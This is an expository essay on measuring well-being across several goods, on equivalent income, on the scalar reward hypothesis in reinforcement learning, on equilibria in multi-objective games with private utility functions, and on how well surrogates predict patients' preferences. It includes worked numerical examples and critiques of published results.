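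Sen suggests relying on dominance where we can. If one person has more than another in every dimension, the first is better off whatever the weights. Fleurbaey and Maniquet (2011), in *A Theory of Fairness and Social Welfare*, describe this as a partial but robust solution to measuring well-being in several dimensions. Dominance ranks fewer pairs of people as the number of dimensions grows. If people's positions in different dimensions are unrelated, one of the two is ahead in every dimension in half of comparisons when there are two dimensions, but in only about one in 500 when there are ten. In practice health, income and education tend to go together, so dominance ranks more pairs than this.

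### When having more of everything isn't being better off

Dominance conflicts with respect for people's own preferences, even though it looks like something everyone could accept. Suppose A cares more about income and values a bundle at health + 3 × income, while B cares more about health and values a bundle at 3 × health + income.

| | A's bundle | B's bundle | Who has more of both goods |
|---|---|---|---|
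| First allocation | (7, 3) | (5, 1) | A |
| Second allocation | (1, 5) | (3, 7) | B |

A values both of A's bundles at 16, since 7 + 9 = 1 + 15. B also values both of B's bundles at 16, since 15 + 1 = 9 + 7. So each is indifferent between the two allocations.

Now suppose that a person with more of both goods is always better off, and that a person is equally well off with two bundles if they are indifferent between them. In the first allocation A is better off than B. B is just as well off in the second allocation as in the first, and so is A. It follows that A is better off than B in the second allocation too, but B has more of both goods there, so B must be better off than A. We have to give up one of the two principles. (The argument never compares A's 16 with B's.)

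An altruist who wants to help the worse-off can therefore go round in a circle.

1. In the first allocation, A has more of both goods. The altruist moves half a unit of each from A to B, which gives A (6.5, 2.5) and B (5.5, 1.5), and considers this an improvement.
2. A now values their bundle at 14 and B values theirs at 18. They would both be just as happy if A had (0.5, 4.5) and B had (3.5, 7.5), so the altruist considers this change neutral.
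3. B now has more of both goods. The altruist moves half a unit of each from B to A, again as an improvement, and reaches the second allocation.
4. Both people are indifferent between the second allocation and the first, so the altruist is back where they started, after two improvements and no losses.

The outcome is even worse if the altruist takes mostly income from A in the first step and mostly health from B in the third, because each person then gives up the good they value most to someone who values it less. With transfers of (0.1, 0.5) from A and (0.5, 0.1) from B, and another neutral change in between, both people value their final bundles at 15.2 instead of 16.

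Fleurbaey and Trannoy (2003), in *The impossibility of a Paretian egalitarian*, prove that this problem is general. If at least two people have different preferences, no ranking of all possible allocations can satisfy both of these principles: a transfer from someone who has more of everything to someone who has less is an improvement, and one allocation is better than another if everyone prefers it. Giving one principle priority and using the other only to break ties doesn't help, because the ranking still contains cycles. If everyone has the same preferences, the two principles can be compatible.

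They are also compatible when two people divide a fixed supply of goods. If A has more of everything than B, A has more than half of each good. For B to have more of everything, A would have to end up with less than half of each, and A couldn't be indifferent to that change. The circle in the example is possible because the total changes from (12, 4) to (4, 12). So an altruist dividing a fixed supply of food and medicine between two people can safely move some of both from the person with more of both to the other. Fleurbaey and Trannoy show that the conflict returns with three people, even if the supply is fixed.

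They think comparing bundles can still be useful when we have no reliable information about what people prefer, as with postgraduate education in countries that have no market for it, or when we have the information but think it would be wrong to use it. For example, a black market in kidneys shows how little money some poor people would accept for a kidney, but few would want social policy to treat that price as the value of those people's health.

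### Equivalent income

The economist Marc Fleurbaey chooses to respect people's preferences and give up dominance. His lecture slides, *Well being measurement and fairness*, present a theorem that no measure of well-being can satisfy both dominance and the *same-preference principle*. Under this principle, if two people have the same preferences, the one with the bundle they both prefer is better off. Fleurbaey proposes comparing people at a common reference point instead.

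A person's *equivalent income* is the income that, combined with a chosen reference level of health, such as normal good health, they would find exactly as good as their actual bundle. Suppose the reference level is 5. A values their bundle at 16, and 5 + 3 × 3.67 is about 16, so A's equivalent income is about 3.67. B's is 1, because 3 × 5 + 1 = 16. These figures are the same in both allocations, so on this measure B is worse off in both, even the second, where B has more health and more income than A.

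In the second allocation, B's health is 2 units below the reference level, and each missing unit is as bad for B as losing 3 units of income. B's income of 7 is therefore only as good for B as an income of 1 at the reference health level. A's health is 4 units below the reference level, but A would give up only a third of a unit of income to regain each missing unit, so A's income of 5 is as good for A as about 3.67 at the reference level.

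The answer depends on the reference level.

| Reference health | A's equivalent income | B's equivalent income | Who is worse off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.33 | 7 | A |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | Neither |
| 5 | 3.67 | 1 | B |

One way to defend a reference level is to ask when it seems right to compare people by income alone. If A and B were both in normal health, B's caring more about health than A wouldn't seem to make either of them worse off, so we could just compare their incomes. That makes normal health a sensible reference. Goods without a normal level, such as free time, are harder to set a reference for because people want such different amounts.

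Fleurbaey and Maniquet describe a related measure that uses the total supply of goods as the reference. It is the fraction of the whole supply that a person would find as good as their own bundle. In the first allocation the supply is (12, 4), and the fractions are two thirds for A and two fifths for B. In the second the supply is (4, 12) and the fractions are reversed. When two people divide a fixed supply, this measure always agrees with dominance, since the person with more of every good has more than half of each. But A's position changes between the allocations even though A is indifferent between them.

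Equivalent income also supplies the missing common unit, which is income at the reference level of health. Choosing that level is an ethical judgment. The method uses only which bundles each person finds equally good, not the size of anyone's utility numbers. Like Caradonna and Raines's common units, it gives an altruist a consistent way to compare people but doesn't show how they feel.

Equivalent income addresses only part of Sen's worry about adaptation. If A has become cheerful about being ill but would still give up as much income as before to be healthy, A's equivalent income stays low while A's reported satisfaction rises. But if A now cares less about health because A has been ill for so long, A's equivalent income rises too. An altruist who suspects this may reasonably hesitate to take anything from A at (1, 5), even though B is worse off by that measure. If B's preferences are incomplete,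 B has only a range of equivalent incomes, which may overlap with A's.

Fleurbaey and Maniquet also report that, under this approach, if a ranking respects preferences over several goods and is even slightly averse to inequality, it must give absolute priority to the worst-off person. Different reference points can still identify different people as the worst off.

### One reward or several

Researchers in reinforcement learning have a similar dispute about goals. They usually train an agent on a scalar reward, a single number at each step, even when they want it to pursue several goals. Richard Sutton's *reward hypothesis* is that we can understand any goal as maximising the expected total of such a number. In 2021, David Silver and colleagues proposed that maximising reward is enough to account for intelligence and all its abilities (recounted in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling,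 Martin and colleagues, 2022). Silver and colleagues accepted that agents can have several objectives, but thought a scalar reward could represent a weighted combination of them.

Peter Vamplew and colleagues disagreed in a 2022 reply. They pointed out that animals have many drives, which work on different timescales. An animal has to respond to pain immediately, but it can put off eating for hours. The value of food also depends on how hungry the animal is, so there is no fixed exchange rate between food and other goods. *From Homeostasis to Resource Sharing* (Pihlakas, 2025) cites this reply in support of giving agents several objectives, including safety.

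The second half of this argument counts against fixed weights, but not against a scalar reward that depends on hunger. The first half is also inconclusive. Evolution may have given animals several drives because together they led to more offspring, in which case a single quantity shaped them all. And an animal with several drives still has to do one thing at a time, so it needs some way to resolve conflicts between them.

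Vamplew and colleagues' practical argument is stronger. Suppose a self-driving car can take a route that needs 20 minutes and 3 litres of fuel or one that needs 26 minutes and 2 litres. If a litre counts as much as 5 minutes, the first route totals 35 and the second 36, so the car takes the first. If the price of fuel then doubles, a car that has learned the time and fuel separately can recalculate the totals as 50 and 46 and switch immediately. A car that has learned only the totals has to learn them again. The separate figures can also show the owner why the car changed routes.

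Bowling and colleagues work out exactly which conditions a goal must meet for the reward hypothesis to hold. They represent a goal as a preference between *histories*, which are sequences of everything the agent observes and does, and between lotteries over histories. Four of their five conditions are the ones von Neumann and Morgenstern used. These four already guarantee a utility for each history, and we can then define the reward for each step as how much it changes the utility of the history so far.

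The trouble is that this reward may depend on everything that has happened before. Most reinforcement learning uses a *Markov* reward, which depends only on the latest step. To guarantee one, Bowling and colleagues add a fifth condition, *temporal γ-indifference*. Suppose the same first step *t* precedes two different futures. The condition says that the difference in value between the futures shrinks by a factor γ(*t*), between 0 and 1, which depends on the step but not on the futures. The utility of a history *h* that begins after *t* then satisfies

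u(*t* followed by *h*) = r(*t*) + γ(*t*) × u(*h*)

where r(*t*) is the reward for the step. For example, if the futures are worth 10 and 4, the step has a reward of −1 and γ is 0.9, the two complete histories are worth 8 and 2.6. The gap has shrunk from 6 to 5.4. Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences fit a reward of this kind exactly when they meet all five conditions.

Some familiar goals can't be represented by any scalar reward, even one that depends on the whole history. Suppose a taxi should earn as much as possible, provided its average safety margin isn't negative. It prefers a plan with earnings of 1 and a margin of 0 to a plan with earnings of 3 and a margin of −1, which isn't allowed. If we mix each plan half and half with a third plan that has earnings of 0 and a margin of 2, the averages become (0.5, 1) and (1.5, 0.5). Both mixtures are allowed, so the taxi now prefers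 the second because it earns more. This reversal violates independence, which a scalar reward requires. Bowling and colleagues give a similar example with a hard constraint.

Other goals violate only the fifth condition. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) shows that no Markov reward can express certain tasks in certain environments, and gives efficient algorithms that check whether such a reward exists and construct one if it does. Bowling and colleagues discuss one of its cases, in which an agent should act differently in two situations but it doesn't matter which action goes with which situation. The value of the second action depends on the first, so the agent or its designer has to record the first.

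*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that the five conditions exclude goals with incomparable or incommensurable parts, so writing a goal as a scalar reward assumes that it has none. The paper recommends being open to other ways of describing goals. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) accepts that Bowling and colleagues' theorem settles the hypothesis on its own terms, but argues that living things don't fit the hypothesis well. It distinguishes the goal that operates across generations from the goals an organism pursues within its lifetime, such as keeping its temperature, acidity and water content steady, and argues that the hypothesis faces independent challenges at each level.

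### What a weighted sum never chooses

Much of the dispute is about whether "scalar" means a weighted sum. Suppose an agent can get one of three bundles of food and drink: (4, 0), (0, 4) or (1.5, 1.5). With a weight of *v* on food and *w* on drink, where neither weight is negative and at least one is positive, the bundles are worth 4*v*, 4*w* and 1.5*v* + 1.5*w*. The larger of 4*v* and 4*w* is at least their average, 2*v* + 2*w*, which is more than 1.5*v* + 1.5*w*. So an agent that maximizes a weighted sum never picks the balanced bundle, whatever the weights, even though neither of the other bundles dominates it.

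A rule that maximises the smaller amount picks the balanced bundle, since its minimum is 1.5 and the others' is 0. The minimum is a single number, and other single numbers also favour the balanced bundle. The product is 2.25 for the balanced bundle and 0 for the others, and the sum of the square roots is about 2.45 for the balanced bundle and 2 for each of the others. The example therefore counts against linear scalarisation, but not against using scalars in general.

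One defence of the weighted sum is that an agent that tosses a coin between (4, 0) and (0, 4) gets (2, 2) on average, which dominates the balanced bundle (1.5, 1.5). If only averages matter, the agent loses nothing by using a weighted sum that ignores the balanced bundle. Averages might be all that matters to a company that sells food and drink over many days, but a creature that has to survive today would get either no drink or no food from the toss. The toss is worth 0 if we take the minimum of each result and then average, but 2 if we average first and then take the minimum.

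Only the first order of calculation gives an expected utility. Under the second, the toss ranks above both of its possible results even though those results rank equally, which violates the independence axiom. Peter Diamond's preference for a fair toss between two people has the same form, but the case for it is weaker with a single agent, because a toss can be fair to two people but a thirsty person gains nothing from having had a fair chance of a drink.

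Even the first order needs care when the agent eats and drinks at different times. Suppose it gets 4 units of food in one step and 4 units of drink in the next. If the reward is the smaller amount in each step, both steps earn 0, although the agent ends up with (4, 4). The reward should instead be the increase in the smaller of the two running totals. The food then earns 0, and the drink earns 4 because it raises the smaller total from 0 to 4. If the agent had drunk first, the food would have earned the 4. This scalar reward depends on history, but it becomes a Markov reward if the agent's observations include its current totals.

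### Needs with an upper limit

Many biological needs have an upper limit as well as a lower one. If the right level of both food and drink is 5, we could give an agent with levels *f* and *d* a score of

−(f − 5)² − (d − 5)²

The agent scores 0 at (5, 5) and −50 at (10, 0), although both pairs sum to 10. Without drink, it can't score above −25 however much it eats. A single number can therefore represent that food doesn't make up for thirst.

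Such limits also matter to an altruist who adds up welfare. Robert Nozick imagined a *utility monster*, who gets so much more out of every resource than anyone else that maximising the sum would mean giving it everything. If B's needs have an upper limit, an altruist has no reason to give B more food once B has had enough. Pihlakas suggests that building bounded needs into artificial agents could keep them from becoming utility monsters. For open-ended goals, such as collecting gold and silver, he recommends diminishing returns, so that an agent with a lot of gold gains more from a little silver than from a little more gold.

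Pihlakas built eight main benchmarks and one simple check to test whether agents can learn such goals. Joel Pyykkö co-authored the early versions. The agents move around a 25-square grid containing food, drink, coins or dangers. They can observe their own internal levels, and they lose points if these are too low or, in most of the tests, too high. In the sharing test, two agents depend on one food square that only one can use at a time, and an agent gains points whenever it lets the other eat.

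The November 2025 version reports scores for three standard learning algorithms (DQN, PPO and A2C), each in three configurations. These agents trained for about a million steps in each of 100 trials, and the grid's layout changed between episodes. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI language model from 2024, had one practice episode and one test episode of 400 steps each. An agent with handwritten rules provides a rough reference for a good score.

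| Benchmark | Random moves | Best trained agent | GPT-4o-mini | Handwritten rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food without limit | 0.9 | 19.9 | 20.0 | 19.9 |
| Food with wandering predators | −3.8 | 19.2 | −67.3 | 18.2 |
| Food with an upper limit | −90.8 | −90.7 | −92.8 | 8.2 |
| Food that regrows | 9.0 | 4.7 | 1.1 | 0.6 |
| Food and drink with upper limits | −181.8 | −182.1 | −185.5 | 16.1 |
| The same, with gold and silver | −176.5 | −173.5 | −167.6 | 16.8 |
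| Shared food | −87.5 | −81.8 | 11.4 | 41.5 |

The best trained agents collected unlimited food almost perfectly and avoided predators, but once food had an upper limit, they did no better than agents that moved at random. Moving at random was the best strategy when food regrew, because random agents took a while to find the food, which gave it time to spread. The handwritten rules did badly there because they didn't account for regrowth.

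When the layout stayed the same in training and testing, one DQN agent and one PPO agent scored close to zero on shared food (−5.5 and −3.6), but the best score for food with an upper limit was still −72.9. Averages can also hide rare failures. In experiments with DQN, Pihlakas saw cases where the agent did well in 95 per cent of trials and failed badly in the rest.

The benchmark itself gives each agent a single average score, and simple handwritten rules earn a good one, so these results don't show that a scalar can't express bounded needs. The agents could also observe their internal levels, so the problem seems to be what they learned rather than what one number can represent. Pihlakas didn't test any agent that learns from the separate scores as a vector, so the benchmarks don't yet show whether that would help. GPT-4o-mini's results are weaker evidence still, because they come from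 a single trial of each test with a small, older model. GPT-4o-mini was the only learner with a positive score on shared food, but it had the lowest score of all the agents when food had an upper limit.

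## Games in which payoffs are vectors and utility functions are private

When agents each care about more than one good, what A gets depends on what B does, which depends on how B weighs the goods. *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making* (Rădulescu, Mannion and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of two commuters, A and B, who can each take a taxi or a train. If both take the taxi, they split the fare. The table shows A's cost and travel time, and B's are the same with the roles reversed.

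| | B takes the taxi | B takes the train |
|---|---|---|
| A takes the taxi | cost 10, time 10 | cost 20, time 10 |
| A takes the train | cost 5, time 30 | cost 5, time 30 |

Suppose A values a unit of time at half a unit of money. A shared taxi then costs A a total of 15, a taxi alone 25 and the train 20, so A wants to take the taxi only if B does. B will certainly take it if B values a unit of time at more than 0.75, and certainly won't if B values it at less than 0.25. A may therefore know every number in the table but not which option to choose, because A doesn't know how B values time.

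In a *multi-objective normal-form game*, each player receives a vector with one entry per objective and has a utility function that turns the vector into a single number. Everyone knows the vectors, but each utility function is private.

The model also covers altruism. If the two entries are A's and B's personal payoffs, both players see the same payoff pair (x, y), and each converts it into an all-in utility using a function the other may not know. This captures part of the forum commenter's objection, since A can't look up B's utility function. But the model still assumes that A can observe how well B is doing, which the commenter also doubted.

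### Equilibrium without utility functions

Games with vector payoffs go back to David Blackwell's work in 1956. Lloyd Shapley and Rigby studied equilibrium in such games in 1959, according to *A utility-based analysis of equilibria in multi-objective normal form games* (Rădulescu, Mannion and colleagues, 2020). In an ordinary game, players are in a *Nash equilibrium* if nobody can get a higher payoff by changing only their own strategy. In Shapley's version, players are in equilibrium if nobody can, by changing only their own strategy, get a payoff vector that *dominates* their current one, meaning that it is at least as good in every entry and better in at least one.

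Shapley and Rigby studied two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss, but the same idea applies to the original prisoner's dilemma. Suppose A and B are altruists who compare payoff pairs by dominance alone. As we saw, neither of a player's two moves then dominates the other, so all four outcomes are equilibria. So is every combination of *mixed strategies*, in which players choose their moves at random with fixed probabilities.

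This equilibrium rules out none of the four outcomes because it uses no information about how the players weigh the two payoffs. A player with an altruism weight below 1/2 defects and one with a weight above 1/2 cooperates, so each outcome is one that some pair of altruists would reach. To predict more, we need to know or assume something about the players' utility functions. Most work on these games has assumed weighted sums, but Rădulescu and colleagues allow functions of any shape.

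### Two ways to take expectations

We saw that the value of an even lottery between (4, 0) and (0, 4) can depend on whether an agent averages before or after applying its utility function. For a player who values a vector (p₁, p₂) at p₁ × p₂, the average utility of the two results is 0, but the average vector, (2, 2), has a utility of 4. The first value is the *expected utility*, called "expected scalarised returns" in the literature, and the second is the *utility of the expectation*, called "scalarised expected returns". The two are always equal when the utility function is a weighted sum, because it doesn't matter whether the averaging or the weighted sum is done first.

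Whether a player should apply its utility function to each payoff or to the average payoff depends on when it uses what it gets. In an example from Rădulescu and colleagues' survey, commuters who can't be late on any day should judge each trip separately, while those who have a monthly travel budget and need to be on time on at least three days in four should judge the average.

The two calculations also give closer results the more often the game is played. If the player faces the lottery *n* times and cares about the average of the *n* results, its expected utility is 4(1 − 1/n), which is 0 for one play, 2 for two plays and 3.96 for a hundred. The utility of the expectation therefore approximates ordinary expected utility well over a long run. It needn't conflict with von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions either, if we treat the whole run as the outcome.

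One game can include both kinds of player. *On Nash Equilibria in Normal-Form Games With Vectorial Payoffs* (Röpke, Roijers and colleagues, 2021) describes an athlete who shares a small gym with an occasional visitor. The athlete's utility is fitness multiplied by strength. If the visitor always uses the treadmill, running gives the athlete (4, 1) and lifting gives (1, 4), so every session has a utility of 4. But if the athlete does each half the time, the average is (2.5, 2.5), which has a utility of 6.25. The visitor cares only about how good each workout is.

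### Games with no equilibrium

If players maximise expected utility, vector payoffs cause no new difficulty. Applying each player's utility function to every cell of the table gives an ordinary game. John Nash proved that every ordinary game with finitely many players and moves has an equilibrium, possibly in mixed strategies.

Rădulescu and colleagues show that this guarantee can fail when players maximise the utility of the expectation. In their smallest example, both players get the same vector.

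| | Column plays L | Column plays R |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays L | (4, 0) | (2, 2) |
| Row plays R | (2, 2) | (0, 4) |

The row player's utility function is p₁² + p₂², which rewards unequal entries, and the column player's is p₁ × p₂, which rewards equal ones. If the entries are two people's payoffs, the column player wants both people to do equally well, while the row player prefers one of them to do very well.

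Suppose the row player plays L with probability *p* and the column player with probability *q*. The average vector is then

(2(p + q), 4 − 2(p + q))

1. The column player gets the most when the entries are equal, which happens when p + q = 1. Whatever *p* is, the column player can achieve this by choosing q = 1 − p. So in any equilibrium the average vector must be (2, 2).
2. At (2, 2), the row player has a utility of 8, the lowest this game allows. The row player can always do better by switching to L or to R in every round. If both players had been mixing equally, for example, always playing L changes the average to (3, 1), with a utility of 10.
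3. The column player then wants to restore the balance, and so on. No pair of strategies satisfies both players, so there is no equilibrium.

If the same players maximize expected utility, they do have an equilibrium. The row player's utilities are 16 when the moves match and 8 when they don't, and the column player's are 0 and 4. If both play each move with equal probability, the row player expects 12 and the column player 2, and neither can gain by changing strategy.

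Röpke and colleagues show that an equilibrium always exists if every player's utility function is continuous and *quasiconcave*, meaning that a mixture of two vectors is never worse than the worse of the two. Weighted sums, the minimum and the product of positive payoffs satisfy this condition, as does Fehr and Schmidt's inequity aversion. So an altruist's wish to avoid very unequal averages doesn't prevent an equilibrium. The row player's function isn't quasiconcave, since (4, 0) and (0, 4) each have a utility of 16 but their average has a utility of 8. Röpke and colleagues also give a game in which both players have this function and no equilibrium exists.

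Their proof treats each mixed strategy as a single move in a larger game. In our example, the row player picks a number *p* between 0 and 1, the column player picks a number *q*, and each gets one utility number. This is an ordinary game except that the players have infinitely many moves. Such games don't always have an equilibrium in which each player picks one move for certain.

An equilibrium reappears if the row player can choose *p* itself at random. Suppose the row player tosses a coin once, then plays L in every round or R in every round, while the column player mixes equally and doesn't see the toss. The average vector is (3, 1) or (1, 3), so the row player gets 10 either way, the most it can get. The column player gets 3, and any other mix would lower its expected utility. But in a long game the column player would soon notice which move the row player was repeating and adjust.

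*Thinking in Trade-Offs* (Röpke, 2026) develops this connection into a general reduction from multi-objective to single-objective games. The thesis works out how Nash equilibria in one kind of game correspond to equilibria in the other, including in "blended" games like the one in the gym. Researchers can therefore use algorithms from one field in the other. Röpke uses a polynomial game and a game of price competition to test a multi-objective version of *fictitious play*, a method in which players respond to how often the others have made each move.

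### Learning about an opponent with a hidden utility function

If B's utility function is private, A can still watch what B does. In *Opponent Learning Awareness and Modelling in Multi-Objective Normal Form Games*, Rădulescu, Verstraeten and colleagues (2020) tested whether watching an opponent helps artificial agents in five games. The row player always had the utility function p₁² + p₂² and the column player p₁ × p₂, and both maximised the utility of their expected payoffs. Each pair of agents played 3,000 rounds, and the researchers repeated this 30 times.

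| Game | Outcomes listed as equilibria | Utility for row and column |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (L, M) | 10 and 3 |
| 2 | (L, L) | 17 and 4 |
| | (M, M) | 13 and 6 |
| 3 | (L, L) | 17 and 4 |
| | (M, M) | 13 and 6 |
| | (R, R) | 10 and 3 |
| 4 and 5 | None | |

Game 4 is the two-move example above with different labels, and game 5 adds a third move.

Three of the listed outcomes aren't quite equilibria. At (L, L) in game 2, the column player gets the vector (4, 1), with a utility of 4. If it plays M one time in six, its average vector becomes about (3.5, 1.17), with a utility of about 4.08. It can also gain a little by mixing at (L, L) and (R, R) in game 3. Each of the three outcomes is close to an exact equilibrium in which the column player mixes, so this doesn't greatly affect how we read the experiments.

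The simplest agents treated the other player as part of the environment. A second type recorded how often the other player had recently made each move. More sophisticated agents also predicted how the other player's strategy would change, and how their own behaviour would affect that change. They did this with a *Gaussian process*, a statistical method for estimating a smooth function from a small amount of data. None of these agents tried to work out the other player's utility function. For comparison, Rădulescu and colleagues also trained agents that were given that function.

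In the first three games, most pairs settled on the listed outcomes. In games 2 and 3, where the row player prefers (L, L) and the column player prefers (M, M), an agent that modelled its opponent got its preferred outcome more often if the opponent didn't model it back. Some of the agents that predicted their opponent's learning behaved very much like agents that had been told the opponent's utility function, so in these games prediction was a good substitute for that knowledge.

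In the two games without equilibria, the column player usually had the advantage when the agents used the simpler methods. But when both agents predicted each other's learning and used a *policy-gradient* method, which adjusts the probability of each move directly, they settled on a compromise. In game 4, both came to play each move half the time. The row player could have got more by always playing the same move, but only until the column player reacted. An agent that expects this reaction has less reason to do so.

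Rădulescu and colleagues describe these compromises as approximate *correlated equilibria*. In a correlated equilibrium, players get private recommendations, and nobody gains by disobeying if the others obey. Their version for a player who gets one lasting recommendation considers only whether the player would gain by switching to a different single move, and ignores mixing moves. In game 4, the column player gets a utility of 3 whether it obeys its recommendation or switches to the other move, but 4 if it mixes the two equally. The column player can therefore gain by disobeying the recommendations that are supposed to make the compromises stable, though the compromises are still interesting as results of learning.

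The agents also had an easier task than most people do. The games had only two players and two objectives, and all used the same pair of utility functions. The agents could observe each other's moves and payoffs after every round, and they had thousands of rounds to learn from.

### When players know only how weights are distributed

In a single encounter with a stranger, A can't learn from B's past moves. Game theorists model this as a *Bayesian game*, in which each player has private information and beliefs about everyone else's. A strategy is a rule that assigns an action to each piece of private information the player might have. In a *Bayesian Nash equilibrium*, each player's rule is a best response, on average, to the others' rules.

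*Achieving Equilibrium under Utility Heterogeneity* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2025; AAAI 2026) applies this to players who each have private weights on several objectives, and states three theorems.

1. If each player knows only that the others' weights are uniformly distributed, the concept of Bayesian Nash equilibrium is "inapplicable".
2. If players can see one another's weights before they act, an equilibrium exists, given standard assumptions about continuity.
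3. If each player's weights are a continuous function of what that player privately observes, an equilibrium exists under similar assumptions. A traveller who is running late, for example, gives more weight to time and less to money.

Li and colleagues conclude that players need access to each other's utility functions, or a structured model of them, to reach an equilibrium. But a simple counterexample shows that the first theorem is wrong. If it were right, an altruist facing a stranger would have a serious problem.

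Take a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 4 for a lone defector, 3 for mutual cooperation, 2 for mutual defection and 0 for a lone cooperator. Each player puts a weight *w* on the other's payoff and 1 − *w* on their own. Each knows their own *w*, but knows only that the other's is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1.

If B cooperates, cooperating costs A 1 and gives B 3, so its advantage for A over defecting is 3w − (1 − w) = 4w − 1. If B defects, cooperating costs A 2 and gives B 2, so its advantage is 4w − 2. If B cooperates with probability *p*, the average advantage is

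4w − 2 + p

Suppose B cooperates whenever B's weight is at least 1/3, which happens with probability 2/3. A's advantage from cooperating is then 4w − 4/3, where w is A's own weight, and this is positive exactly when w is above 1/3. So A should follow the same rule as B, and by the same argument so should B. This is a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, although neither player sees the other's weight.

The proof wrongly assumes that A must know B's move to form an expectation about it. Li and colleagues correctly write A's belief about B's weights as a uniform distribution. They then argue that A can't form an expectation about B's move because B's strategy isn't *measurable* with respect to A's private information, which means roughly that A can't tell from that information what B will do. But that only means A is uncertain. To calculate an average, A needs only a distribution over B's weights and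 a rule that turns those weights into moves. Li and colleagues have both, since their definition of a strategy requires it to be measurable with respect to B's information.

Their third theorem also contradicts the first. We can count a player's own weights as part of that player's private observation. The weights are then trivially a continuous function of the observation, so the third theorem implies that an equilibrium exists in the case where the first theorem rules one out.

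The usual existence results also assume that players know only the distribution of one another's private information. If there are finitely many possible weights and moves, we can treat each version of a player, such as "B with a weight of 0.2" and "B with a weight of 0.7", as a separate player. This gives an ordinary finite game, so Nash's theorem applies. With a continuous range of weights, the proof needs further conditions, such as continuous payoffs and independent weights, but players still don't need to see each other's weights.

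Privacy can still leave both players worse off. If A and B each have a weight of 0.3 and both know it, mutual cooperation is an equilibrium, because each prefers to cooperate if the other does. Mutual defection is also an equilibrium. If the weights are private, both defect under the rule above, because 0.3 is less than 1/3 and the risk of meeting a defector is too high. They get 2 each instead of 3, and may never learn that they could have trusted each other.

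### Training agents together

Li and colleagues' learning method doesn't depend on the first theorem. They train all the agents together, using a shared network that takes every agent's observations, actions and weights as input. The network uses *attention*, a technique for learning how much each agent's situation matters for predicting another's rewards. For each agent, the network predicts a vector of long-run rewards, with one entry per objective. The agent's weights turn this vector into a single score, which guides how the agent changes its behaviour. After training, each agent acts on its own observations and weights without communicating with the others.

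Li and colleagues tested the method in nine simulated environments, with ten training runs in each. The method scored higher than all five alternatives in every environment on their main measure, the average of all agents' utilities. In one alternative, agents saw everyone's weights even while acting, and in another, they learned with only their own observations and weights.

| Environment | Attention during training | Agents see all weights | Agents see only their own weights |
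|---|---|---|---|
| Catch a fleeing target | 528.1 | 255.9 | 161.0 |
| Escort a moving target | 613.8 | 569.9 | 290.0 |
| Carry a package together | −25.8 | −31.4 | −102.4 |
| Spread out over landmarks | −53.8 | −128.3 | −130.7 |

Seeing everyone's weights usually helped, though it made almost no difference when agents had to spread out over landmarks. The attention-based agents did even better without seeing the others' weights while acting, because they had learned during training how agents with different weights behave. This is useful to a company that trains a fleet of robots, but strangers rarely get to train together with all their preferences visible.

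On a second measure, which rewards finding a wide range of good trade-offs between objectives, the attention-based method came first in six of the nine environments.

Li and colleagues present the poor results of agents that saw only their own weights as support for their first theorem. But in these tests every agent's weights were a linear function of its own observations, and their third theorem guarantees an equilibrium in that case. The poor results therefore suggest that the agents had trouble learning, not that no equilibrium existed.

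The tests don't show that the attention-based agents came close to an equilibrium either. To check that, one would have to retrain a single agent while the others stayed fixed and measure how much it gained. A high average utility isn't enough, because mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma also gives a high average, yet either selfish player would gain by defecting.

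## Finding out what another agent values

Even with a settled altruism weight, A can't help B much if A is wrong about what B values. According to the forum commenter, two common mistakes are to act on what A would want in B's place and to act on what A thinks B ought to want.

Suppose A can pay 2 to arrange a weekend for B. B would get 6 from a concert, 2 from a hike and 1 from a language course. A would choose the hike if A were in B's place, and thinks B ought to take the course. With an altruism weight of 1/2, only the concert is worth paying for, since it is the only option for which half of B's gain is more than 2. But if A wrongly assumes that B would get 6 from the hike, A pays for the hike and B gains only 2.

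"In B's place" is also ambiguous. A can imagine having B's money and free time but keeping A's own tastes, or having B's tastes as well. Only the second gives the right answer, and it requires A to know B's tastes already.

### Preferences or welfare

A also has to decide whether to aim at what B wants or at what is good for B. These differ for the hungry mother who would rather feed her child. Making her eat the sandwich might do more for her welfare, but it seems strange to help people in a way they would ask you not to. That is a reason for A to aim at B's preferences.

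A thought experiment about a machine that wants the world to contain as many paperclips as possible makes it less attractive to equate an agent's welfare with the satisfaction of its preferences. The machine's preferences are clear, but it is much less clear that paperclips are good *for* it, especially if it feels nothing. Its preferences can even be satisfied without it existing. If A could use some metal either to build the machine, which would then make a million paperclips, or to make two million paperclips directly, making them directly would better satisfy the machine's preferences.

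If A counts all preferences, enough machines that want paperclips could oblige A to make paperclips instead of curing diseases, and enough distant sadists could oblige A to let someone suffer. A can refuse to count such preferences, but then A is relying on its own view of what is worth having. As a compromise, A could help B get things that B wants and that A can also see as good for B. B will usually be glad of the help, though B might have preferred something else.

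When patients can't make their own medical decisions, a surrogate, usually a relative, decides for them. *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* distinguishes two standards for these decisions. *Substituted judgment* means choosing what the patient would have chosen, and *best interests* means choosing what most promotes the patient's well-being. In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, five of 26 experienced surrogates said they wouldn't use software that predicts patients' choices because they decided by the patient's best interests. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* cites a study in which 78 per cent of surrogates focused more on the patient's well-being than on the patient's preferences.

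### How well people judge each other

Surrogates often get patients' preferences wrong even when researchers ask only for a prediction. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006) reviewed 16 studies with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. According to *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007), researchers asked patients whether they would want a treatment in a hypothetical situation, such as resuscitation during a coma from which they were unlikely to wake. Each surrogate separately predicted the patient's answers. Across the studies, surrogates were right 68 per cent of the time, and did no better if the patient had chosen them or had discussed treatment with them.

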